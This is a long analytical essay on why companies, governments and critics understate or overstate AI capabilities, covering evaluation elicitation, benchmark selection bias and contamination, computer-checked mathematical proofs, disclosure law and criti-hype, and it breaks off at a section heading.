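OpenAI's figures showed outsiders a trend they could not have measured. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score had improved by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. They left out one model because OpenAI was still using it only internally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that this model is a further step beyond the released GPT-6.2.

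Companies have ordinary reasons to hold a model back. Safety tests take time, a large model may cost too much to offer to the public, and rivals can train their own models on its answers. A company may also want its own researchers to use the model first. Holding a model back becomes understatement only if it leaves people thinking that the released products are the best the company has. Anthropic, for example, announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos, so people knew the model existed. Most people who follow AI closely assume that companies have stronger unreleased models, but have to guess how much stronger.

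After OpenAI published, other companies did too, roughly as Grossman and Milgrom would have predicted. Within a day, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and announced a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to IT之家's *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026). Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish too, and Anthropic released its own curve on December 4.

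Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan pointed out two weaknesses in the measure. Each company tests on its own private code, so the scales differ, and the score doesn't reflect later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both score about 0.904 but get 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A company could therefore publish an accurate perplexity score and still lead outsiders to underestimate its best model.

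Outside inspectors could help if they see everything. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Assessors who work on agreed questions may never learn about a model if nobody mentions it to them.

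### Safety rules and low scores

The leading AI companies have promised to add stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguards cost money, annoy users and can delay a release. The company usually runs the relevant test itself, and a low score lets it avoid these problems.

Testers can easily get a low score without cheating. A model may fail because they gave it no tools, let it give up early or rejected a correct answer for being in the wrong format. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies did it badly. On some tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, whereas METR had got 0.51 from the same model. When other researchers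 repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, one set of scores rose from 5% to 100%.

The number of attempts allowed also affects a model's score. A model that succeeds on one try in ten will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, if the tries are independent. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed several attempts and reported about 0.72. Both figures are true, but the second is a better guide to what a patient user could get, at least on tasks where the user can recognise a good answer.

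Stein-Perlman also complained that companies did not explain why their results meant a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it just below the danger threshold without saying what score would have crossed it. The companies maintained that their results, taken together, showed no dangerous capability. DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Anthropic said its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. It also accepted that its larger model, Claude Opus 4, might be dangerous, but ruled this out for Sonnet 4.

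Companies publish too little for a systematic count, so Stein-Perlman chose the examples for effect and acknowledged doing so. Better testing also did not always change the conclusion, since Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking skills. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one reader defended high thresholds because short tests make AI look more capable than it is on real projects, which demand long memory and continuous learning. This argument was reasonable in 2025 but has weakened as AI agents have learned to complete long tasks.

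This doesn't prove that anyone wanted the low scores. A company that tests carelessly but reports what it believes has not understated anything. The incentive has its effect earlier, when a manager decides how many weeks to spend looking for a capability the company would rather not find.

Companies sometimes report that a model is highly capable even when doing so brings them extra obligations. On September 1, 2026, two days before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and devise attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. It required the company to add stronger safeguards, though a frightening rating can also attract customers.

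### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI offered to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", and under their agreement Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

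The clause gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to insist that AGI was still far away. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared an early announcement. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He may well have been right, but his company had billions of dollars at stake in whether people agreed with him.

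In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. News reports put that share at 20%, so if the panel rejected a declaration, Microsoft would continue to receive $2 billion of every $10 billion in OpenAI's revenue.

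Six months later, the partners removed most of the remaining incentive. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch* reported that Greg Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. The remark did not change the published terms, whereas under the old contract Microsoft's lawyers would have contested it. Ending the clause removed a reason to exaggerate or play down the claim, but it also means that nobody with a contract at stake has to examine the claim closely.

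### Workers and courts

Employers who want to automate jobs have a reason to understate the technology to the people who hold those jobs. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents in which the robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. The documents suggested saying "advanced technology" instead of words such as "automation" and "AI", and "cobot", a robot that works with people, instead of "robot". Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans, and that it had not told executives to avoid those words. Other companies tell investors that AI explains their job cuts, and a large employer can have reasons to give workers and investors different accounts.

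A modest description of AI can help a company avoid blame in court. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, Microsoft argued in March 2024 that copyright law was no more an obstacle to language models than to the video recorder. The comparison presents the model as a neutral tool whose users decide what to copy. It is a weak example of understatement because it doesn't deny any particular ability, but it is much more modest than the way companies describe AI at product launches.

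The same motive can also produce overstatement. In a small Canadian case, also from 2024, Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. According to the tribunal's summary, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

### What governments conceal

Revealing a new military capability may help a government deter a rival or reassure an ally, but it also gives the rival time to prepare. The choice depends on how long the capability would stay useful once rivals know about it. An aircraft carrier is still useful after everyone has seen it, but a secret method of breaking into a computer network may stop working within days, once the owner repairs the flaw. Much of what AI can now do for intelligence agencies is closer to the break-in method, which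 is a strong reason to keep it secret.

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that officials should also consider how and through which channel to reveal a capability. They could brief an ally in private, for example. The paper focuses on costly signals, which a rival can believe because bluffing would hurt the sender. A state can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or spend money it cannot recover on testing facilities. It can accept obligations that continue for years, such as regular checks on the chips in its data centres. Or it can spend money up front that it may later recoup, for example on AI systems whose workings people can inspect.

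These signals work only if someone can see what the company gave up. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier. If the pause happened as described, it set OpenAI back, but rivals have only the company's word for it.

The best-documented case of a government hiding a major advance in computing is from Britain. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use that number to encode a message, but decoding it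 requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the published number. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a related way for two strangers to agree on a key.

GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had published a method very like Cocks's in 1977. Their work came to protect internet shopping and banking. For about two decades, anyone who judged British intelligence by the open literature would have thought it was behind the universities in a field where it had been several years ahead.

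That history shows that governments can know more than they publish, but it doesn't justify assuming that they have secret AGI. Ellis and Cocks needed little more than time to think, whereas training a leading AI model takes huge data centres, scarce chips and hundreds of specialists, most of whom work for companies. A government would therefore find it much harder to get years ahead unnoticed.

It is easier for a government to know more than the public about the companies' models. In May 2026 the United States signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June set up classified testing and a voluntary arrangement that may give the government access to models for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier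 Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). By August officials were keeping even the rules for reviewing models private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report on what a model can attack would help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling when officials are understating or overstating a model's abilities.

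### The AI effect

People also underrate AI when they gain nothing by doing so. One example is the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling something intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". In 1958 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw thought that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people said it had merely searched through a great many moves.

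Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess, so its victory was good evidence that chess needs less general intelligence than people had supposed. It can be reasonable to change your mind about a test after learning how a machine passed it, but not to change the standard every time without ever saying in advance what would count as intelligence.

In strategic understatement, unlike the AI effect, the speaker hides something they know. Someone who calls a phone's route planner "just software" is only disagreeing about what to call it, since anyone can see what it does. A company that withholds a test result leaves other people wrong about the facts. When a speaker plays down a system, it helps to ask whether they have private evidence, whether they would lose something by sharing it, and what they said beforehand. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation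 refused to call Astra's high score AGI in September 2026, but it had already written in December 2024 that passing its test would not amount to AGI.

### What the law makes companies disclose

US law punishes false claims far more readily than silence. In April 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors cannot sue over an omission under the main rule against securities fraud unless it made something the company said misleading. A company that says nothing about a powerful internal model is therefore usually safe from such lawsuits, but investors can sue a company that claims to have a model it doesn't have.

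California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. For models they use only internally, they must send summaries of the catastrophic risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so officials may learn about an internal model without voters ever hearing of it.

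SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It is one of the few rules aimed directly at understatement. However, it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would probably protect a developer that ran weak tests and reported the results honestly.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar plan and is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office to oversee those developers.

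The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Developers must keep technical documents, including test results, for the EU's AI Office. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ calculations in training, which may happen well before the model is released. A voluntary code of practice addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint more directly than either American law, because signatories agree to put as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as a realistic misuser would. Most of what companies send to EU regulators stays confidential.

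On September 29, 2026, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

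All of these measures focus on danger. They don't require a company whose unreleased model could do most of an accountant's work to tell accountants, and neither California nor New York requires the company to publish how far its best internal model is ahead of the one it sells. Governments have given themselves even more freedom to withhold information. The EU's act exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so an agency that made a discovery like Cocks's today could still keep it secret.

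## Demonstrations, benchmark scores and proofs as evidence

An inflated claim about AI usually begins with a real result, and it can develop without anyone lying. A program does well at a task, and its makers show the best run. A press officer leaves out the conditions that made the run possible, and an executive or journalist then describes it in broader terms than the task supports. How much the result can be exaggerated depends on the type of evidence. Viewers can't tell from a film how many attempts failed, while a computer-checked proof leaves almost no room to dispute whether the theorem is true.

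### SHRDLU and the Gemini video

Terry Winograd wrote a program called SHRDLU for his 1971 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It simulated a table of coloured blocks and a robot arm, and a user could type questions and commands in ordinary English. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the dialogue that made SHRDLU famous. In it, Winograd asks whether anything is "bigger than every pyramid" but narrower than the thing supporting it. SHRDLU answers correctly, and elsewhere in the dialogue it works out what pronouns refer to, points out ambiguous questions and answers questions about its own actions.

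To many readers, SHRDLU seemed to understand English. A psychology journal devoted a whole issue to Winograd's thesis, and textbooks reprinted the dialogue for decades. But Winograd had made the problem manageable by limiting the program to a table with a few kinds of object, and he had written separate code for each verb. SHRDLU would have needed more code to discuss cooking or contract law. Researchers hoped that its techniques would lead to more general language programs, but they did not. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program had never worked reliably, even with blocks. Readers had seen only questions that SHRDLU could answer, so they could not tell how many others it would fail to answer.

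Google achieved a similar effect with video editing. On December 6, 2023, it introduced its Gemini models with a six-minute film in which a person draws a duck, shuffles cups and makes hand gestures while a voice comments immediately, as if it were watching and listening. Google explained in a blog post that its staff had given Gemini still images and typed prompts. The voice in the film recognises a silent game of rock, paper, scissors, but in the blog post's version the model received pictures of all three hand positions together, with a hint that they came from a game.

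In a note under the film, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the spoken conversation had never taken place. After Bloomberg's Parmy Olson pointed this out, Google's Oriol Vinyals replied that the prompts and answers were real and that the film illustrated what using Gemini "could look like". The film was false about what Gemini did in December 2023, and Google had the evidence to know it. It was accurate as a forecast, since OpenAI showed a model holding a live conversation through a phone camera in May 2024 and Google released a similar feature in 2025.

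Both demonstrations would have been much less misleading if strangers had chosen the questions. Anyone can now ask a released chatbot their own questions, so people would soon expose a faked video of one. This check works less well for robots and unreleased models, which outsiders can't try, and it may not expose a hidden human worker who supplies the answers.

### Choosing which scores to publish

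A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so its result is an average rather than a hand-picked example. A company can still choose which result to publish. Singh and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The researchers examined two million contests among 243 models from 42 providers, held between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

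Entering many versions of a model and reporting only the best rating can help a developer even if the versions are equally good, because ratings vary by chance. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. If chance moves a rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will look about 20 points better than it is, on average.

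New votes after the release should gradually correct a lucky rating, but they won't correct for a company choosing the version that voters like best. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The version Meta released came 32nd when the site tested it.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which sells competing models. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. This is a better response to the charge of favouritism than to the statistical problem, because the best of 27 results is a biased estimate even if every provider is allowed 27 tries.

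### Leaked questions

A benchmark's questions may also have been in a model's training data. Developers train language models on much of the public web, where people post benchmark questions along with the answers. A model that has memorised an answer gets the same mark as one that works it out. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this by writing about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular school arithmetic test. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well as before. Leaked questions can therefore inflate a score without explaining all of it, and testing on new questions helps show by how much.

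Keeping the questions secret helps, although outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. In January 2025 Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath test, acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI was keeping another set that OpenAI had not seen. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a score on the unseen set is better evidence than a score on the rest.

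### From a score to "reasoning"

Even an honest score on fresh questions can lead to an inflated claim if someone describes it too broadly. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), recommends asking exactly what the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

Salaudeen and colleagues examined how far a high score on GPQA, their main example, could support claims like "graduate-level reasoning", which Anthropic had advertised. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right.

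| What someone claims from a high score | What GPQA tested | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences | The same thing | Mostly |
| It accurately answers graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Three sciences, with no open-ended questions | More evidence needed, for example from medicine and engineering |
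| It has general reasoning ability | No logic puzzles, philosophy or other reasoning outside science | Largely not |

The researchers describe their grading as subjective, and someone else might grade the middle row more generously. But the bottom row's grade is hard to dispute. To change it, a company would have to show that GPQA scores correlate with performance on other kinds of reasoning, such as real graduate exams or problems outside science.

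Scores on small tests also vary by chance. A model that would get 85% of all such questions right will usually score between about 82% and 88% on a set of 448, depending on which questions are included. A two-point lead on a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The three questions test an argument, and a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. GPQA could not show whether the models of 2025 had general reasoning ability. Unsolved mathematical problems provided better evidence about one kind of reasoning in 2026 because, unlike the answers to benchmark questions, their solutions could not have leaked beforehand.

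### The Erdős problems

That advantage disappears if the answer already exists and nobody has noticed. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Mark Sellke of OpenAI reported that he and a colleague had used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

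The change of a couple of words made a literature search sound like a series of discoveries. Bloom's site listed a problem as open when Bloom knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found the solutions in already published papers. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to TokenFeed's *An AI disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years*, and Weil deleted it. An accurate post would still have described an impressive result, since a solution can go unnoticed for decades in a paper that uses different terms for the same problem.

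OpenAI was more careful seven months later, when it published a disproof of an Erdős conjecture together with comments from Bloom and two other leading mathematicians, Noga Alon and Melanie Wood. Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of dots on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that broke the limit. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the disproof was the first AI proof that would probably have been published in mathematics' top journal if humans alone had produced it.

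### What a computer-checked proof settles

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of Astra, with a 249-page manuscript. All ten came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will flag the proof as incomplete. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the files contained no "sorry".

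Anyone can run the kernel, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. A human still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in English. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. But reading the statement and its definitions takes far less work than checking 249 pages of argument.

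The announcement of a correct proof can still be wrong. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* originally described the problems as having seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in 1,000 or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said its central argument first appeared in a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator.

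Another result was that some groups, a kind of algebraic structure, cannot be approximated in a particular way by simpler ones. The key step in the proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in their paper, and he blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the announcement. OpenAI then changed the wording. The dispute did not undermine the theorems, because the evidence for them was in the Lean files, but there was no such evidence for the claim about a decade without progress.

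### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The same distinction applies to the most famous result of the year. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had found a "singularity", a point where the equations break down (Kakaes, *Transformation*). The computer-checked proof shows that a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed.

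Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). OpenAI denies having seen the work, and denies that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could have influenced its model.

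Neither side doubts the theorem. In a statement quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had extended an existing line of research to smooth forces "with a great deal of help from LLMs". He credited the main ideas of that research to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and thought that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A reader can accept the theorem without deciding who deserves credit for it. Deciding that would require evidence of who knew what and when, which Lean can't provide.

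### The mathematicians' declaration

Before most of these proofs appeared, mathematicians had objected to the way companies announce such results. On June 2, 2026, a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the declaration tells policymakers that technology companies have a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do, and it advises governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. More than 150 mathematicians had signed it at its release (Tangermann, *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI*), and the number of signatories later passed 2,600.

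The authors object to companies announcing results on "market timelines", often without a paper that other mathematicians can examine. They also object to using particular mathematical tasks to measure a commercial product's general reasoning, the same inference that Salaudeen and colleagues criticised. The August 2026 announcement soon supported their complaint about credit.

The declaration's warning about correctness holds up less well today. It says that AI can produce arguments that look right but aren't, and that translating between formal and ordinary mathematics can hide mistakes. Both points remain true of proofs that nobody has checked. But the declaration reflects the state of AI in May 2026, and it recommends formal verification where appropriate. Mathematicians also have their own interests, including jobs, grants and credit for discoveries, so their claims need checking as carefully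 as a company's.

### Gebru and Bender's essay

In September 2026, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender made a broader attack, covering claims about hacking as well as mathematics. In *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of their MIT Technology Review essay *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, they ask whether the public is seeing civilisation-changing breakthroughs or only marketing. InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026) summarises their charges about mathematics, some of which hold up better than others.

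They say that mathematicians who were at first impressed by Astra's results later found them less novel than they had seemed. Howlett's reporting supports this for two of the ten results, and OpenAI's rewording amounts to a concession. But the steps in the proof were the less novel part, and nobody had previously proved that a group of the second kind existed.

They also say that some mathematicians accused OpenAI of plagiarism and research misconduct. Miller made this accusation and said the pattern looked systematic. Fournier-Facio's account is milder, since he credits OpenAI's mathematicians with good intentions. The accusation concerns the company's conduct, not its model's abilities.

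Their claim that Astra made no profound intellectual leap is harder to test, because "profound" has no agreed measure. The remark about a missing leap in Howlett's article is the journalist's own. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers behind the group theory result, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". Human mathematicians also prove many theorems by combining other people's ideas.

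Gebru and Bender also cite Buckmaster's complaint. It is good evidence of a dispute over credit but poor evidence that companies exaggerate what AI can do in mathematics. Buckmaster relied heavily on language models himself, and Wright (2026), in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, quotes him as saying that "the game is up".

Gebru and Bender's best point is that mathematics and programming suit AI developers because a computer can check the answers. The Leiden declaration also notes that automatic checking provides almost unlimited feedback for training. Success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to success in fields such as family law, where no program can mark the answer. But automatic checking also makes the mathematical claims unusually trustworthy. Gebru and Bender are right to distrust the step from a theorem to "superintelligence", though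 nothing in the record supports the conclusion that the theorems themselves were marketing.

### What outsiders can check cheaply

By late 2026, the easiest claim to check was that a theorem with a Lean proof is true. Someone who knows the subject can read the formal statement and check the proof with Lean's kernel on an ordinary computer. It is also easy to test whether a released model can do a particular job. For example, an accountant can give it fifty recent cases that have never been online and count the mistakes.

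Checking that a result is new takes much more work, because an expert has to know or search the literature. In August 2026 mathematicians needed several days to find the missing credit in ten results. On October 6, OpenAI released more than 350 results at once, including a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", according to The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026). According to an AI-generated summary attached to the article, some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn. If each paper took an expert five working days to check, one person would need about seven and a half years to check them all. OpenAI had by then set up an outside group to advise on reviewing and communicating such results, which it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The advisers could catch missing citations before publication if they have enough time with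 each paper.

Outsiders usually cannot check how often a model fails. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave a cost of less than $2,000 for each of the ten August results but did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. If it had tried 100 problems in all at $2,000 each, each success would have cost $20,000. The Leiden declaration calls for more openness about such things. Rodrigo Ochigame, who helped write it, complained after the May disproof about the lack of transparency over methods and computing resources, in remarks quoted by Silicon Reckoner. A company could address most of these concerns by listing the problems before it starts and publishing every outcome, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

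## Warnings of danger as advertising

In its announcements about mathematics, OpenAI boasted of something most people would welcome. A company can also advertise a system by warning people about it, since a program that is too dangerous to release must be powerful. A warning may persuade people better than a boast because they tend to trust statements that seem to hurt the speaker. But if the warning brings in customers, it doesn't hurt the company and deserves no extra trust.

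### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a technology's advertised power for granted and so helps to advertise it. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about Meta's "mind-control ray". Meta wants investors to believe that its technology is extremely effective at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds repeats that sales pitch without asking whether the advertisements work that well. Vice interviewed Vinsel about criti-hype in discussions of AI for *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

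Vinsel was writing about critics, but a company can start the process itself by warning that its new model could cause a disaster. Journalists can't test an unreleased model, so their stories rely mostly on the company's account. Officials ask for briefings because overlooking a real danger would hurt them far more than an unnecessary meeting. Their attention makes the warning look confirmed, although they may know little more than the journalists. Investors conclude that the company is ahead of its rivals, and customers want either the model or protection from it. The warning is also a risk for the company, because officials may respond with restrictions.

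### GPT-2

The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a short prompt with a page of fairly convincing prose. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, and at first published only a much smaller version. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted the world needed time to prepare, according to The Economist's *Mythical monster* (2026). OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

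GPT-2 did little harm, but the worry about cheap machine-written text was reasonable, if early. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by 2025 the volunteers who maintain free software were receiving "mostly slop" from language models in their bug reports. OpenAI also had no product to sell when it gave its warning in February 2019. It did need investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, but nothing shows that the warning persuaded Microsoft.

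### Claude Mythos

Amodei later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. On April 7, 2026, the company announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

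Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair their software before criminals had a similar tool. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

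The alarm spread quickly. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote about the danger, Anthropic discussed Mythos's abilities with US officials, and a British government laboratory tested the model. Even people who worried about Anthropic's power often accepted its account of the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now held "incredibly powerful" means of breaking into software. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, treated the danger as real and objected to leaving such power in so few hands. Such criticism is criti-hype only if the critic has no evidence for the power being criticised, so whether the label fits depends on what Mythos could do.

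Nine weeks after the announcement, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards. Within three days a US government order forced it offline, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone (quoted in Willison, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30.

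### The case against Anthropic

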